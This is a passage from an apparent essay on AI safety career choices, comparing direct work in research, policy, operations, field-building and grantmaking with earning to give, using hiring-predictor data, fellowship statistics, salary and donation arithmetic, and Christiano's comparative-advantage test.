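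People often claim that the best programmers produce ten times as much as the average programmer. Daniel and Todd believe that some engineers do produce ten times as much as others, but the sources they found for such claims include a Google executive's remark and a Netflix slide that cites no sources.

Researchers also disagree about the shape of these differences. In 2012, O'Boyle and Aguinis argued that individual performance follows a power law. This distribution is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few people at the top account for an unusually large share of the total, and the very best can be hundreds of times better than the median. In *Is individual job performance distributed according to a power law?* (2017), Spain, Credé and colleagues replied that this conclusion does not follow from the evidence, because other distributions can produce similar data. One is the *lognormal*, which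 arises when many factors multiply together.

Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis (2026), in *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors*, tested the rival curves on research grants won by 1,323 American computer scientists and 524 biologists. A lognormal curve fitted the top 80% of each group, but a power law did not. For the computer scientists, a curve with an even thinner tail also narrowly passed. Tails also became thinner in periods when funding was temporarily easier to win. The researchers take the lognormal shape as a sign that skill had a fair chance to accumulate, but luck that multiplies over a career could produce the same curve.

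Whether a distribution is called heavy-tailed or thin-tailed matters less than the dispute suggests. The top 1% of physicists wrote 4.0% of the papers, a heavy-tailed result, while the top 1% of workers in jobs like cooking produced 3.7% of the output, a thin-tailed one. A reader made this objection in a comment on *How much does performance differ between people*, the forum post that accompanied the review, pointing out that a distribution can be mathematically heavy-tailed without much of the total being concentrated at the top. Daniel and Todd suggest comparing shares directly. They finished their review a little less confident that predictable, very large differences are widespread, though they still think such differences are common in complex work.

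### How well early signals predict performance

Large differences between people help Hannah choose a career only if she can tell in advance where she would fall. A lottery also has a few big winners, but nobody can predict who they will be.

Science offers the best evidence that success is partly predictable. Among contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, each extra point is associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications later and 4.5% more citations, so ten extra points would correspond to about 55% more citations. Sinatra and colleagues also predicted physicists' later citation records fairly well from their first 20 or 50 papers. But Daniel and Todd point out that old papers keep collecting citations, so such a forecast can be accurate without predicting much about the quality of future work. Most people considering a career change also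 have no papers in the new field to judge by.

Employers usually rely on other signals. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report how strongly each signal correlates with later job performance, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Most of their estimates are lower than Schmidt and Hunter's from 1998, which employers relied on for decades. The last column of the table converts each correlation into the chance that the higher-scoring of two random applicants would be the better worker, assuming scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

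| Signal | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Chance of picking the better of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Sample of the work | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

The old figures were too high because researchers overcorrected for a statistical problem. An employer can observe the performance only of the people it hired, who differ from one another less than the applicants did, and this makes a test look less useful than it is. Researchers corrected for this using studies that followed applicants into their jobs. But about 80% of the studies tested people who were already employed and hadn't been selected by that test, so their results needed little correction. An older 80,000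 Hours article said the best predictors correlate at 0.5 to 0.65 with performance, relying on estimates that Sackett and colleagues have since lowered. Several signals together predict performance better than one. The average correlation across all combinations of five common signals was 0.47.

Suppose Hannah does better in a structured interview than 84% of applicants, which puts her one standard deviation above the average. Her expected job performance is 0.42 of a standard deviation above the average. In complex jobs such as medicine, the standard deviation of output among applicants is about 47.5% of the mean, so she should expect to produce 20% more than the average applicant. To expect 50% more, she would have to interview better than about 159 out of 160 applicants. If output varied as much as the number of papers that physicists write, she would only have to interview better than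 34 out of 35.

So a good interview is weak evidence that someone will far outperform other applicants. It is even weaker evidence that she will outperform the researchers donors could fund instead, because those researchers have usually already passed a selection process. Sackett and colleagues add that work samples and knowledge tests do not suit applicants who would learn the skill after being hired. Hannah has written software for years, so a coding test would give some evidence of her ability, while a research test would mostly show that she has not done research.

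### Technical research

Many newcomers to technical AI safety now start with a fellowship, working with an experienced researcher for a few months. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS is one of the best known, and its autumn 2026 fellowship runs for ten weeks, mainly in Berkeley and London. About 2,200 people applied for the summer (MATS, 2026). A usual cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors (MATS, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*), so there was roughly one place for every eighteen applicants. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025.

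A low acceptance rate doesn't measure how good the applicants were, because it depends on how many people applied. In summer 2025, MATS accepted about 7% of those who completed every stage of its application. Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, from a smaller programme, argues that an individual applicant's chance may be higher than the overall rate suggests. Pivotal also grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025, and MATS is moving from two cohorts a year to three. But MATS reports that its fellows' coding-test scores and mentors' ratings have kept rising, so its standard has probably risen too.

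A rejection is weaker evidence about a person's fit than it seems. Reviewers with thousands of applications have little time for each, and even careful selection is only moderately accurate. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* mentions people who miss out because of a visa or their location. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* is by someone who applied with no machine-learning experience on their CV and joined a stream run with OpenAI's safety team. People who get in are more likely to write about it, so the post shows that this can happen but not how often.

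Between 2,000 and 2,500 people will probably finish fellowships in 2026 and then need work. MATS says that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety and 10% founded organisations in the field. They faced far less competition from other fellows when looking for work, and MATS is more prestigious than most programmes, so its 80% figure is a poor forecast for someone finishing a short remote fellowship this year. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the field as a whole.

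The field has a greater shortage of people to supervise these newcomers. Hiring managers told MATS that they have too few experienced researchers, so they choose only juniors who can work with little help. Research managers, who keep several projects on track and help the people running them, seem especially hard to find. They don't have to be brilliant researchers to do the job well, and if Hannah has led a team of engineers, she may fit it better than the research job she has been imagining.

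Coding and research agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, are probably making it harder for juniors to get hired. Employers' impression is that recent progress in AI has made them need senior people more. A likely reason is that an experienced researcher can give an agent the programming and routine experiments that a junior would once have done and learned from. But nobody seems to have counted junior vacancies in AI safety before and after the agents arrived. It is also unclear whether agents help an outsider like Hannah, who could use them to run experiments she couldn't have programmed alone, more than they help her competitors.

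Information security work includes keeping AI models from being stolen. In a recent analysis, nearly half of the AI company jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board asked for security skills, yet very few fellowships teach security for AI. Holden Karnofsky, who was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy at the time, wrote in Cold Takes' *Jobs that can help with the most important century* that one more good person in security might be as valuable as one more in alignment. He also considered security an easier path, because beginners can learn from the large security profession outside AI. Some of this advice may be out of date, since AI systems with strong hacking skills could change what security staff do.

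### Policy

For many policy jobs, a person's fit depends first on requirements that talent can't replace. Some government posts are open only to citizens, so a non-citizen's personal fit for them is zero, however well they write. Others require a security clearance or a degree in law or public policy. People working on American policy usually have to spend much of the year in Washington, and those working on European Union policy will probably have to live in Brussels.

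Among people who meet these conditions, employers seem to most want two kinds. The first kind understands the technology well enough to write standards or assess a test, and also knows how laws and regulations are made. The second is an experienced political operator who knows which official to call and when a proposal has a chance. People learn little of this from reading, so employers often expect an internship in government or similar experience. An engineer can start becoming the first kind of candidate with her present skills, but probably not the second.

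Karnofsky listed government and think-tank work as suitable for generalists but warned that it probably takes a long time to have an impact. He thought expertise on AI in other countries would be especially valuable, particularly countries that might later develop major AI projects and are hard to learn about from outside.

Less public evidence exists about hiring for policy work than for any other part of the field. The fullest public account of what employers want dates from 2023, when most of today's government AI safety bodies were new or did not yet exist, and the newer evidence is unpublished. Between 15 and 20 fellowships prepare people for policy work, and one guess is that they produce several hundred graduates a year. At least a few left places unfilled despite having many applicants. This suggests that many applicants lack basic requirements, though reviewers may also have rejected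 people who would have done well.

### Operations and field-building

Finance and legal posts in operations can go to people from outside the field. Programme managers and people who manage hiring usually need to understand AI safety and know who works in it, so organisations tend to look for them inside the community. Senior operations staff seem to be the scarcest, because employers typically find either experienced people with no interest in AI safety or committed people with no experience. A good head of operations can make it possible to hire several researchers, so a vacancy there can limit research hiring.

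The field trains few people for this work. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports an estimate by Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support newcomers, of about 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and about 300 others. By the earlier staff count, about 600 people in the field did technical research in 2025 and 500 did everything else. The comparison is inexact because "research" in the estimate may include policy research. Even so, the field is training almost seven times as many researchers as other staff, while its organisations employ nearly equal numbers of each.

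According to the same article, one round of a three-month fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, drew thousands of applications. The think tank was also looking for somebody to help run the fellowship at the same time, and it heard from only a few qualified people. A shortage like this raises the relative fit of anyone who can do the job. Hannah's engineering skills are common in the community, so if she is also good at organising people, she may stand out more in operations than in research.

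Besides running courses, field-builders advise newcomers on their careers, support university groups and organise events. 80,000 Hours says that they need no particular credentials and quotes a colleague's advice that anyone who would be good at almost anything should do this work. Field-builders also have to judge which skills the field will need and which people to encourage, which is hard to learn from books. Newcomers have few ways to learn this judgment. The Generator Residency helps people start a project over three months, and the Pathfinder Fellowship trains student organisers, though most of its graduates have so far gone into research.

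Field-building has disadvantages for people who may later want to leave it. 80,000 Hours says that it usually pays less than technical work and is less impressive to employers outside AI safety, and that moving into it from research or policy is easier than moving back. 80,000 Hours, which does field-building itself, also predicts that the social and entrepreneurial skills involved will be hard to automate, which would protect field-builders better than junior programmers.

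One argument for field-building is that one field-builder can bring in many others. BlueDot Impact, with a staff of seven, has taught more than 7,000 people, and 80,000 Hours says that nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time jobs in AI safety. If BlueDot made each of them only about 10% more likely to join the field, it would be responsible for nearly 100 careers. But the 10% is an assumption, and the 1,000 is hard to reconcile with a field of about 1,100 full-time staff in September 2025. Either the field is much larger than that count, or BlueDot counts a broader range of jobs as AI safety. Nearly everybody agrees that field-building helped the field grow, but we can't tell from these figures how much one more field-builder would add.

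### Choosing grants

The few dozen grantmakers in the field direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Besides reading applications, they look for problems that nobody is working on, persuade suitable people to start organisations, help applicants improve their plans, and explain to senior colleagues why a grant is worth making. One former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving spent about a third of his time on things other than grants, such as advising organisations and introducing people to each other.

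Grantmaking suits people who are good judges of others and would rather know something about many projects than know one thoroughly. It brings little public recognition, because when a grant succeeds, the credit goes to the people who did the work. Grantmakers also have to turn down applicants who care deeply about their projects.

People disagree about how much experience grantmaking takes. 80,000 Hours has described it as a job to take after becoming an expert in a field, perhaps after managing a team at an AI company. But some grantmakers took it as their first full-time job in AI safety, and a member of Coefficient Giving's technical team says that even junior colleagues can help shape its strategy. Critics say that grantmakers in AI policy often lack practical experience of advocacy. A grantmaker who started young replied that advocates learn little from experience because they rarely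 find out which of their actions worked. He may be right, though someone in his position would be likely to believe this.

Grantmaking teams have grown quickly from a small base. Longview Philanthropy went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical team tripled. Many people, mostly grantmakers themselves, report that more grantmakers are needed and that they are hard to find, and a further wave of money would increase the need. Grantmakers' best-known success is the $250,000 that Open Philanthropy gave in 2019 to a student project that became MATS. People chose this example after the project had succeeded, so it does not show how an average grant turns out.

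### Waiting for a great fit

Karnofsky advised people against rushing into one of these jobs as a mediocre fit. He thought it better, if necessary, to stay out of AI work while building skills and waiting for a great fit, because most of the jobs offer little supervision and a person who misunderstands the risks can do harm as well as waste time. He also warned against heroic effort, which he had seen damage people's mental health and decisions, and recommended working about as hard as one would in any other good job. *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research* agrees that it can be worth spending substantial time building skills for a role that is not yet a good match.

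Someone who can donate in the meantime loses less by waiting than it seems. While Hannah keeps her job, her donations pay for half a year of an ordinary researcher's work every year. In direct work she would add *v* − 1 researcher-years each year, because her salary could have paid an ordinary researcher for a year. If the role were a mediocre fit, *v* would probably be below the threshold of 1.5, so she would do more good by staying in her current job.

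Suppose instead that she would produce 1.6 units a year if she moved now, or 2 units a year after two years of studying in the evenings. If the work remains useful for *H* years, moving now gains 0.6*H* units. Waiting gains 0.5 a year from her donations for two years and then 1 a year from her work, for a total of *H* − 1. Waiting is better if *H* is more than 2.5. For somebody with the same abilities who would donate nothing while waiting, it is better only if *H* is more than 5.

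If Hannah has only the 12 to 18 months that Rodriguez fears, she should move now, provided that her *v* is already above 1.5. If it isn't, the short deadline is a reason to keep donating. If she has ten years, two years of preparation would easily be worth it.

The calculation depends on her learning faster outside the field than in it. If a year of direct work would teach her as much as a year of evening study, she gains nothing by waiting once her *v* is above 1.5. Most people probably learn a job faster by doing it. Waiting also leaves her uncertain whether she is good at the work, and she may spend years preparing for something that doesn't suit her. A short project or a conversation with someone in the job would take little time or money and give her better evidence. If agents continue to reduce the demand for juniors, the entry-level job she is preparing for may be gone by the time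 she is ready.

The case for waiting therefore depends on whether experience gained elsewhere is useful in the job. A security engineer, an accountant or a civil servant can gain the senior experience that AI safety employers say they lack while working outside the field. Managing engineers for two more years would help Hannah become a research manager. It would help her less as a field-builder, who needs to know the people and arguments in AI safety, which change too quickly to learn well from a distance.

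## Earning potential and what machine-learning engineers give up

Hannah can estimate *e*, the donation she would stop making if she left her job, much more accurately than *v*, because she knows what she earns and most of the other steps are arithmetic. The estimate matters even more for researchers at the leading AI companies, some of whom now earn enough to fund several other researchers.

### From a salary to a donation

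Suppose a donor earns *P* in a year, counting both salary and shares, and needs *L* to live on after tax. If tax takes a fraction *t* of the income she keeps, she has to keep *L* ÷ (1 − *t*) before tax. If she can deduct everything she gives from her taxable income, the most she can give is

*P* − *L* ÷ (1 − *t*).

This figure is somewhat too high for an American donor, because the law caps the charitable deduction and she still owes payroll tax on earnings she gives away.

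Few people give everything they could. 80,000 Hours' *Why and how to earn to give* reports that Kaufman and his wife usually aimed to give as much as half of their income, and their $2 million over thirteen years comes to about $154,000 a year. Many donors promise a tenth. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* cites a Financial Times finding that more than 60 current and former Anthropic employees have pledged at least 10% of their income through Giving What We Can. In the rule, *e* should be the amount a person will actually give, which may be far less than the most she could give.

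Large technology companies often match employees' donations, but in 2022 the usual limit was about $10,000 a year. Anthropic is far more generous. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* describes how it matches employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports that it adds three shares for each one given by longer-serving staff and one for each given by newer staff. The match reportedly covers only gifts to charities, not to lobbying groups. A donor should count the match only if the company would otherwise have spent the money on something less useful.

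Finally, the donor may lose the job, leave it or stop giving. If the chance that she continues is *p* each year, the expected number of years of giving in the next *N* years is

1 + *p* + *p*² + … = (1 − *p*^N) ÷ (1 − *p*).

With *p* at 90%, someone who plans to give for ten years should expect to give for about 6.5. This estimate is pessimistic about people who lose a job, since many find another that pays as well, but it makes some allowance for people who give less after they have children or buy a house.

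### Three engineers

Ruth writes software for an insurance company and earns $135,980, the US median for software developers in May 2025 according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. WageDex, a site that republishes the Bureau's data, lists $82,460 at the 10th percentile and $214,670 at the 90th, and a median of $174,410 in California. These figures leave out shares, which matter little to Ruth but are a large part of pay at the biggest companies.

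Omar is a machine-learning engineer at one of those companies. The Bureau has no separate category for his job, so his pay here is estimated at $250,000 in salary and $150,000 a year in shares. As of 2022, successful engineers at top companies could reach more than $500,000 in total annual pay after a few years.

Ingrid is a researcher at a frontier AI company, one of the few that build the most capable models. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026), a job advert from March, lists a salary range of $350,000 to $500,000, so suppose she earns $425,000. Her shares are harder to estimate. Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on staff in its latest reported quarter, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026). That is over $322,000 for the quarter for each of about 5,300 people, nearly two-thirds of it in shares.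 At that rate, the average employee's shares cost the company about $830,000 a year.

The true average is probably higher. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026) reports that Anthropic had not yet counted the cost of its restricted stock units, which are shares promised to employees if they stay. The company planned to start doing so in the quarter when it listed on the stock market.

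OpenAI's averages are higher still. Its British company spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff in 2025, or about £2.3 million each, according to Ingham's (2026) calculation from its accounts in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*. Across the whole company, stock compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*.

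A few very large pay packages can raise these averages far above what most employees receive. Meta, for example, offered some senior researchers hundreds of millions of dollars. Ingrid's shares are therefore set at $500,000 a year.

The table assumes Ruth needs $60,000 a year after tax and pays 20% tax on the income she keeps, while Omar and Ingrid need $90,000 and pay 25%. Each gives away half of what is left. Ingrid would lose perhaps two-fifths of her shares to tax when she received them, so the table assumes she gives the remaining $300,000, which Anthropic matches one for one, and $102,500 in cash.

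| | Ruth | Omar | Ingrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $136,000 (official median) | $250,000 (estimate) | $425,000 (middle of advertised range) |
| Shares per year | 0 | $150,000 (estimate) | $500,000 (estimate) |
| Income needed for living costs and tax | $75,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Left over | $61,000 | $280,000 | $805,000 |
| Gift | $30,500 | $140,000 | $402,500 |
| Employer's match | 0 | $10,000 | $300,000 |
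| **Total per year** | **$30,500** | **$150,000** | **$702,500** |
| Expected total over ten years | $199,000 | $977,000 | $4.6 million |
| *v* needed for direct work | 1.2 | 2.0 | 5.7 |

The last row uses the same cost per researcher as Hannah's threshold. Ruth must be only a little better than the researcher donors would otherwise hire, but Ingrid must be worth nearly six of them. On the same assumptions, Hannah could give $65,000 a year before any match, which is close to the $75,000 she has in mind. A $10,000 match on her $75,000 would raise her threshold only from 1.5 to about 1.6.

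Living costs affect Ruth's result much more than Ingrid's. If each of them needed another $20,000 a year after tax, perhaps for a child, Ruth's gift would fall by 41% and Ingrid's by 3%. Ingrid's result depends far more on how much she gives than on her living costs. If she gave a tenth of her pay, all of it in shares, the match would bring her donation to $185,000 and her threshold would be 2.2. Whether she should leave therefore depends partly on an honest guess about what she would do with the money if she stayed.

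### When the donation is in shares

Ingrid can't give shares she hasn't received. Most of Anthropic's restricted stock units vest, or become the employee's own, over four years. Even then, the employee may not be free to sell them. Before Anthropic listed in November 2026, staff depended on the company to arrange sales. In one sale in May 2025, employees with at least two years at the company could sell up to a fifth of their shares, with a limit of $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*.

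The listing replaced that arrangement with a timetable for transferring shares. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports that eligible holders could transfer up to 10% of the covered shares from the first day of trading, and another 35% after the company publishes its annual results. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027.

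The share price can also fall in the meantime. Anthropic listed at $83 a share, and the price rose to about $95 before falling below $83 within a week. If Ingrid's shares lost half their value, she could donate $427,500 a year including the match, and her threshold would fall from 5.7 to 3.9.

An employee keeps her vested shares whether she stays or leaves, so they shouldn't count in *e*. Anthropic's outstanding options let staff buy shares at an average price of $2.89, so someone who joined early might be able to donate millions of dollars after leaving. If she left for a nonprofit, she would give up only future salary, unvested shares and perhaps the match. A new colleague with much less wealth could have a larger *e*, because most of his shares haven't vested. The early employee's wealth is also weak evidence of her ability, since much of it is due to when she joined.

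### Skill raises both sides

A machine-learning engineer's skills help with both pay and safety research, whereas if Ruth were a gifted accountant, her skill would raise her salary but do little for her research. The Anthropic advert is for people who can build and run careful machine-learning experiments, and similar adverts list experience with reinforcement learning, large language models and computing clusters as an advantage. Big companies pay Omar well for much the same abilities, so his high salary is some evidence that he would be good at safety research. It also indicates how much the field would lose if he stopped donating.

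Which side rises faster depends on how pay relates to research ability. Suppose an engineer on $250,000 would produce 1.2 units in direct work. Without a match, she could donate $65,000, so her threshold is 1.43 units, more than she would produce, and she should keep earning. Now suppose a better engineer earns twice as much and would produce twice as much research. He could donate $190,000, nearly three times as much, because his living costs are the same as hers. His threshold is 2.27 units, but he would produce 2.4, so he should do direct work.

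The better engineer should switch to research because each researcher costs the nonprofit $150,000, however good they are. If research output rises in proportion to pay, donating and switching are equally valuable for an engineer paid about $409,000, and those paid more should switch. But a generous donation match can reverse the answer. On the same assumption, an engineer with Ingrid's pay would produce 4.4 units of research, which is more than the 3.7 needed to justify switching without the match but less than the 5.7 needed with it.

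There is no good reason to expect research output to rise in proportion to pay. Ingrid's pay is 6.8 times Ruth's, but physicists at the 99th percentile wrote only 3.8 times as many papers as the median physicist. If safety researchers vary in output about as much as physicists do, pay at the frontier companies varies more than research output. In that case, most of the best-paid people should earn and donate, unless they can contribute something other than more papers.

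80,000 Hours has remarked that some people in direct work could have donated over $500,000 a year. If they chose well, either they are worth more than 4.3 ordinary researchers, the threshold for a donation of that size, or money buys less good research than this calculation assumes. The remark shows that high earners sometimes judge their own work to be worth that much, but not that they are right, because nobody has measured their *v*. People who could give on that scale are less unusual at today's frontier pay, since Ingrid would give over $400,000 before any match.

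In *Earn To Give $1M/year or Work Directly?*, a discussion on a forum for effective altruists, one commenter asked what kind of direct work would be worth more than donating $2 million a year. At $150,000 per researcher, it would have to be worth more than 14 ordinary researchers. Physicists at the 99th percentile collected 7.5 times the median number of citations, so even an outstanding researcher working alone would probably fall short.

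A person would more plausibly reach 14 by making many others more productive. In 2021, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that a good engineer working on the company's computing systems could easily make them 10% more efficient. On a research team of 150 people, that would be worth 15 researchers. The engineer would get full credit for that gain only if the company could not have hired someone else to do the same work, and a company that pays this well usually can. Founders have a stronger claim to credit, because an organisation may not exist without them.

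Moving to a safety team at an AI company would also be a better option for Ingrid than leaving for a nonprofit. The table's salary for her comes from an advertisement for an alignment research job, so she could do that work at the same salary. OpenAI advertised its head of preparedness, a senior post concerned with AI risk, at $555,000 a year plus shares. Anthropic offers $500,000 to $850,000 for a post that asks for experience building training environments or large-scale machine-learning systems.

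Suppose Ingrid held that job at $675,000, the middle of the range, and could move to alignment research at $425,000 with the same shares. She would earn $250,000 less and, if she gives half her salary, donate $125,000 less. Since *w* drops out at an AI company, she should move if *v*, her advantage over the person the company would otherwise hire, is above 0.83 of an ordinary researcher. That is hard when the other candidate has also passed Anthropic's interviews, but far easier than being worth six researchers.

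If her current job also speeds up the development of dangerous systems, she should subtract that harm from the value of staying, which lowers the *v* she needs for any alternative.

People who leave for a short time may lose more than you would expect from the yearly figures. One senior engineer at Google estimated in 2022 that leaving a top company for two years and then returning would cost about $2 million over a lifetime, because of lost shares and slower promotion. If he would have donated half of that, his two years of direct work would have to be worth about 8.7 researcher-years, or 4.3 per year, to match the donations.

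### How long the pay will last

Everybody in the table might have fewer than ten years of high pay left. Nottingham, a blogger, argues that someone in a London technology job paying $55,000 to $200,000 can donate for only about two to six years before cheaper AI labour replaces them. Nottingham thinks they would give less than $100,000 to $300,000 in that time and should instead prepare for a world with much more capable AI, for example by learning to manage people or getting to know the most advanced AI systems well. If Ruth planned to give for only three years, she would donate about $83,000, enough to fund a little over half a year of a researcher's work.

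A reader replied that this argument assumes a singularity soon, meaning a rapid acceleration in AI progress that transforms the economy, and was not convinced that one is coming. The reader added that the engineer could use her salary to fund careers in AI safety in the meantime. The reader is right that the two-to-six-year estimate depends almost entirely on a forecast of AI progress, so someone who expects gradual change has no reason to accept the estimate.

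Employment figures do not yet show technology salaries disappearing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects jobs for software developers, quality analysts and testers to grow by 10% between 2025 and 2035, much faster than the average for all occupations. An older projection was for 15.8% growth by 2034 for developers alone. The Bureau may have become less optimistic, although the two figures cover different groups. Official projections rely heavily on past trends, so they would probably miss a sudden collapse.

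So far, Anthropic has kept hiring quickly even though AI now writes most of its code. Its models wrote 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, and its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Over roughly the same period, its workforce grew from about 940 to 5,300.

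However, that is one very successful company, and its staff count includes lawyers and salespeople as well as engineers. Its revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, so it now needs far fewer people for each dollar of sales. If its products let other firms manage with fewer engineers, those job losses would appear in other companies' figures. The evidence counts against the claim that AI is already ending these careers, but it is little help in predicting what happens when AI can do an engineer's whole job.

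Shortening the period from ten years to three cuts the expected donations of all three engineers by 58%. Omar would give about $407,000 instead of $977,000, and Ingrid $1.9 million instead of $4.6 million. But the rule compares a year of a person's donations with a year of her direct work. If automation ended Ruth's job and the research job she was considering at the same time, her donations and her research would shrink together and her decision would stay the same. A short window favours direct work only if the research would stay useful after her salary ended, or if early work on the problem is worth more than later work. Nottingham's advice is therefore better suited to people who would lead teams or set research priorities than to people who would write experimental code, which AI agents already write well.

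Unlike a salary, shares protect a donor against this risk. If AI replaced most engineers, shares in a leading AI company would probably become more valuable, so Ingrid might lose her job and still have more to give. Ruth could get some protection by investing part of her savings in such companies. Neither would help much if the dangerous period came first. An employee whose shares vest evenly over four years would receive only a quarter to three-eighths of them in the next 12 to 18 months, so if Rodriguez is right about that period, Ingrid should count mainly her salary as money she can give.

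Hannah's plan to study for two years while she keeps donating also depends on her keeping her job. If she lost it after one year and spent the second studying without pay, her donations would pay for half a researcher-year instead of a whole one. Waiting would then beat moving now only if the work stayed useful for more than 3.75 years, instead of 2.5.

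## The marginal hire: whom your donation would pay

Hannah's threshold of 1.5 and Ingrid's of 5.7 both depend on $150,000 paying for a year's work by an ordinary researcher who would otherwise have done nothing useful for the field. A donation pays for the *marginal hire*, the person an organisation would take on if it had slightly more money. That person may cost far more than $150,000, or may already have useful work in the field.

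### Christiano's test

In rough draft notes, Paul Christiano (2013) built the comparison around the marginal hire. Suppose Hannah works for a safety nonprofit, where she produces a value *V* each year. She could quit and earn a salary *S* in a job that does nothing for the field. Christiano assumes that she would spend the same amount on herself either way, and that paying her nonprofit salary is how she would want to use the money anyway. If she quits, the nonprofit can therefore use all of *S*, partly from her donation and partly from the salary she no longer draws.

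The nonprofit spends this money on Alice, who earns *S′* in an unrelated job and would produce *V′* at the nonprofit. Christiano expects Alice to move for roughly what she earns now. So *S* pays for *S* ÷ *S′* people like her, and together they produce *V′* × *S* ÷ *S′*. Hannah should quit only if this is more than *V*, which is the same as

*V′* ÷ *S′* > *V* ÷ *S*.

Suppose Hannah would produce 2 units of AI safety work a year, or could earn $250,000 elsewhere and donate it. Alice earns $150,000 and would produce 1 unit. Hannah's donation would hire 1.67 people like Alice, who would produce 1.67 units, so Hannah should stay in safety work. If Alice would produce 1.3 units, the same donation would buy 2.17 units, and Hannah should quit to earn and donate. This is Ricardo's test of comparative advantage, with market pay as the second product.

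The test agrees with the rule *v* > *m*(*e* + *w*) when Hannah's living costs and taxes equal *w*, the amount the nonprofit would spend on her. Her salary *S* is then *e* + *w*, and Alice's value per dollar, *V′* ÷ *S′*, is *m*. Alice provides a unit of value for $150,000, so Hannah needs a *V* above 1.67. The earlier threshold was 1.5 because Hannah keeps $175,000 for living costs and taxes, $25,000 more than the nonprofit would spend on her, and so gives less. Christiano corrects for part of this by not counting as income the extra money a person must spend because of her job to live equally well. If a banker has to rent a flat near an expensive office, the extra rent doesn't count as pay.

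Some mistakes cancel when you compare ratios. If Hannah thinks she is 20% more able than she is, she will probably overestimate both *V* and *S*, and the ratio will hardly change. She also doesn't have to put a value on the research itself, only to judge whether she or Alice is better suited to it relative to their other jobs.

### Why an able person would take the salary

Christiano wrote the notes partly to answer a common argument for earning to give. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2014) gives a version of it. Sophie, a graduate, can earn $50,000 a year as a doctor for a charity or an average of $150,000 in a lucrative career. If she takes the lucrative job and gives away $100,000 a year, she lives on the same income as a charity worker and pays for two charity workers.

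MacAskill also guesses that she could give to charities ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have worked for, and that half of the good she did as a charity worker would have happened without her. He multiplies two by ten by two and concludes that she would do 40 times as much good by donating. If she is choosing between working on AI safety and funding it, the factor of ten mostly disappears, leaving a factor of about four.

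In Christiano's version, a talented young person could earn $20 million over a career in finance or technology, enough to employ several researchers for their whole working lives. He asks why people who could earn that much would consider a researcher's salary. A replacement who is as able as Sophie and cares about money as much as most people do will want $150,000. That is exactly the sum of Sophie's gift and the salary she doesn't draw, so the charity gets one equally able person in her place and gains nothing.

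Part of the explanation may be that people overestimate their own future earnings or underestimate how hard the research is. Christiano had also seen many people turn down at least twice the salary to do work they enjoyed. Such people are cheap to hire for their ability, but money alone won't attract them, because they want a job they find compelling.

He describes four situations in which a donor can get more than she gives up. In the simplest, her skills don't fit the project. A tax lawyer may be worth $400,000 a year to a law firm and very little to a team studying how AI models deceive people, so she should pay somebody else to do the research.

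Another reason to fund someone else's work is that some people get a satisfaction from doing good directly that the donor doesn't need. Some lawyers accept lower pay at nonprofits because they like feeling useful. If the donor would feel just as useful after writing a cheque, she can fund one of these lawyers instead of doing the work herself.

A donor may also be willing to do a job that others avoid, such as one with 80-hour weeks. Christiano warns that this is a reason to earn and donate only if she minds the hours less than other applicants do, and if long hours would add more to her earnings than to her work on the project. Many researchers could also do more by working evenings, so being willing to work long hours isn't automatically a reason to go into banking.

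Finally, some people would take a pay cut to do good but would not donate the same amount if they kept their higher-paid job. Suppose a machine-learning engineer would leave a $400,000 job for a $150,000 post in AI safety, but if she stayed in industry she would spend the extra $250,000 on a house. A donor can bring her into the field for $150,000, though her market salary is $400,000. Christiano measures the donor's gain by the pay cut people will take. This gain depends on hiring people who aren't already working on the problem. He adds that people attracted by a general wish to help may not care much about the particular project, so the arrangement works best for jobs with a well-defined task.

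If the engineer would otherwise have donated the $250,000, hiring her is no longer a bargain, because the field gains her work but loses her donation. The same applies to the Carlies and Daves. If a Carlie leaves direct work, her $4 donation and the $2 salary she frees up could pay three Daves, who together would produce the 3 units she did. But each Dave would stop donating $2, so he costs the field $4 in total, and the $6 buys only 1.5 units.

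### Marketable skills and commitment

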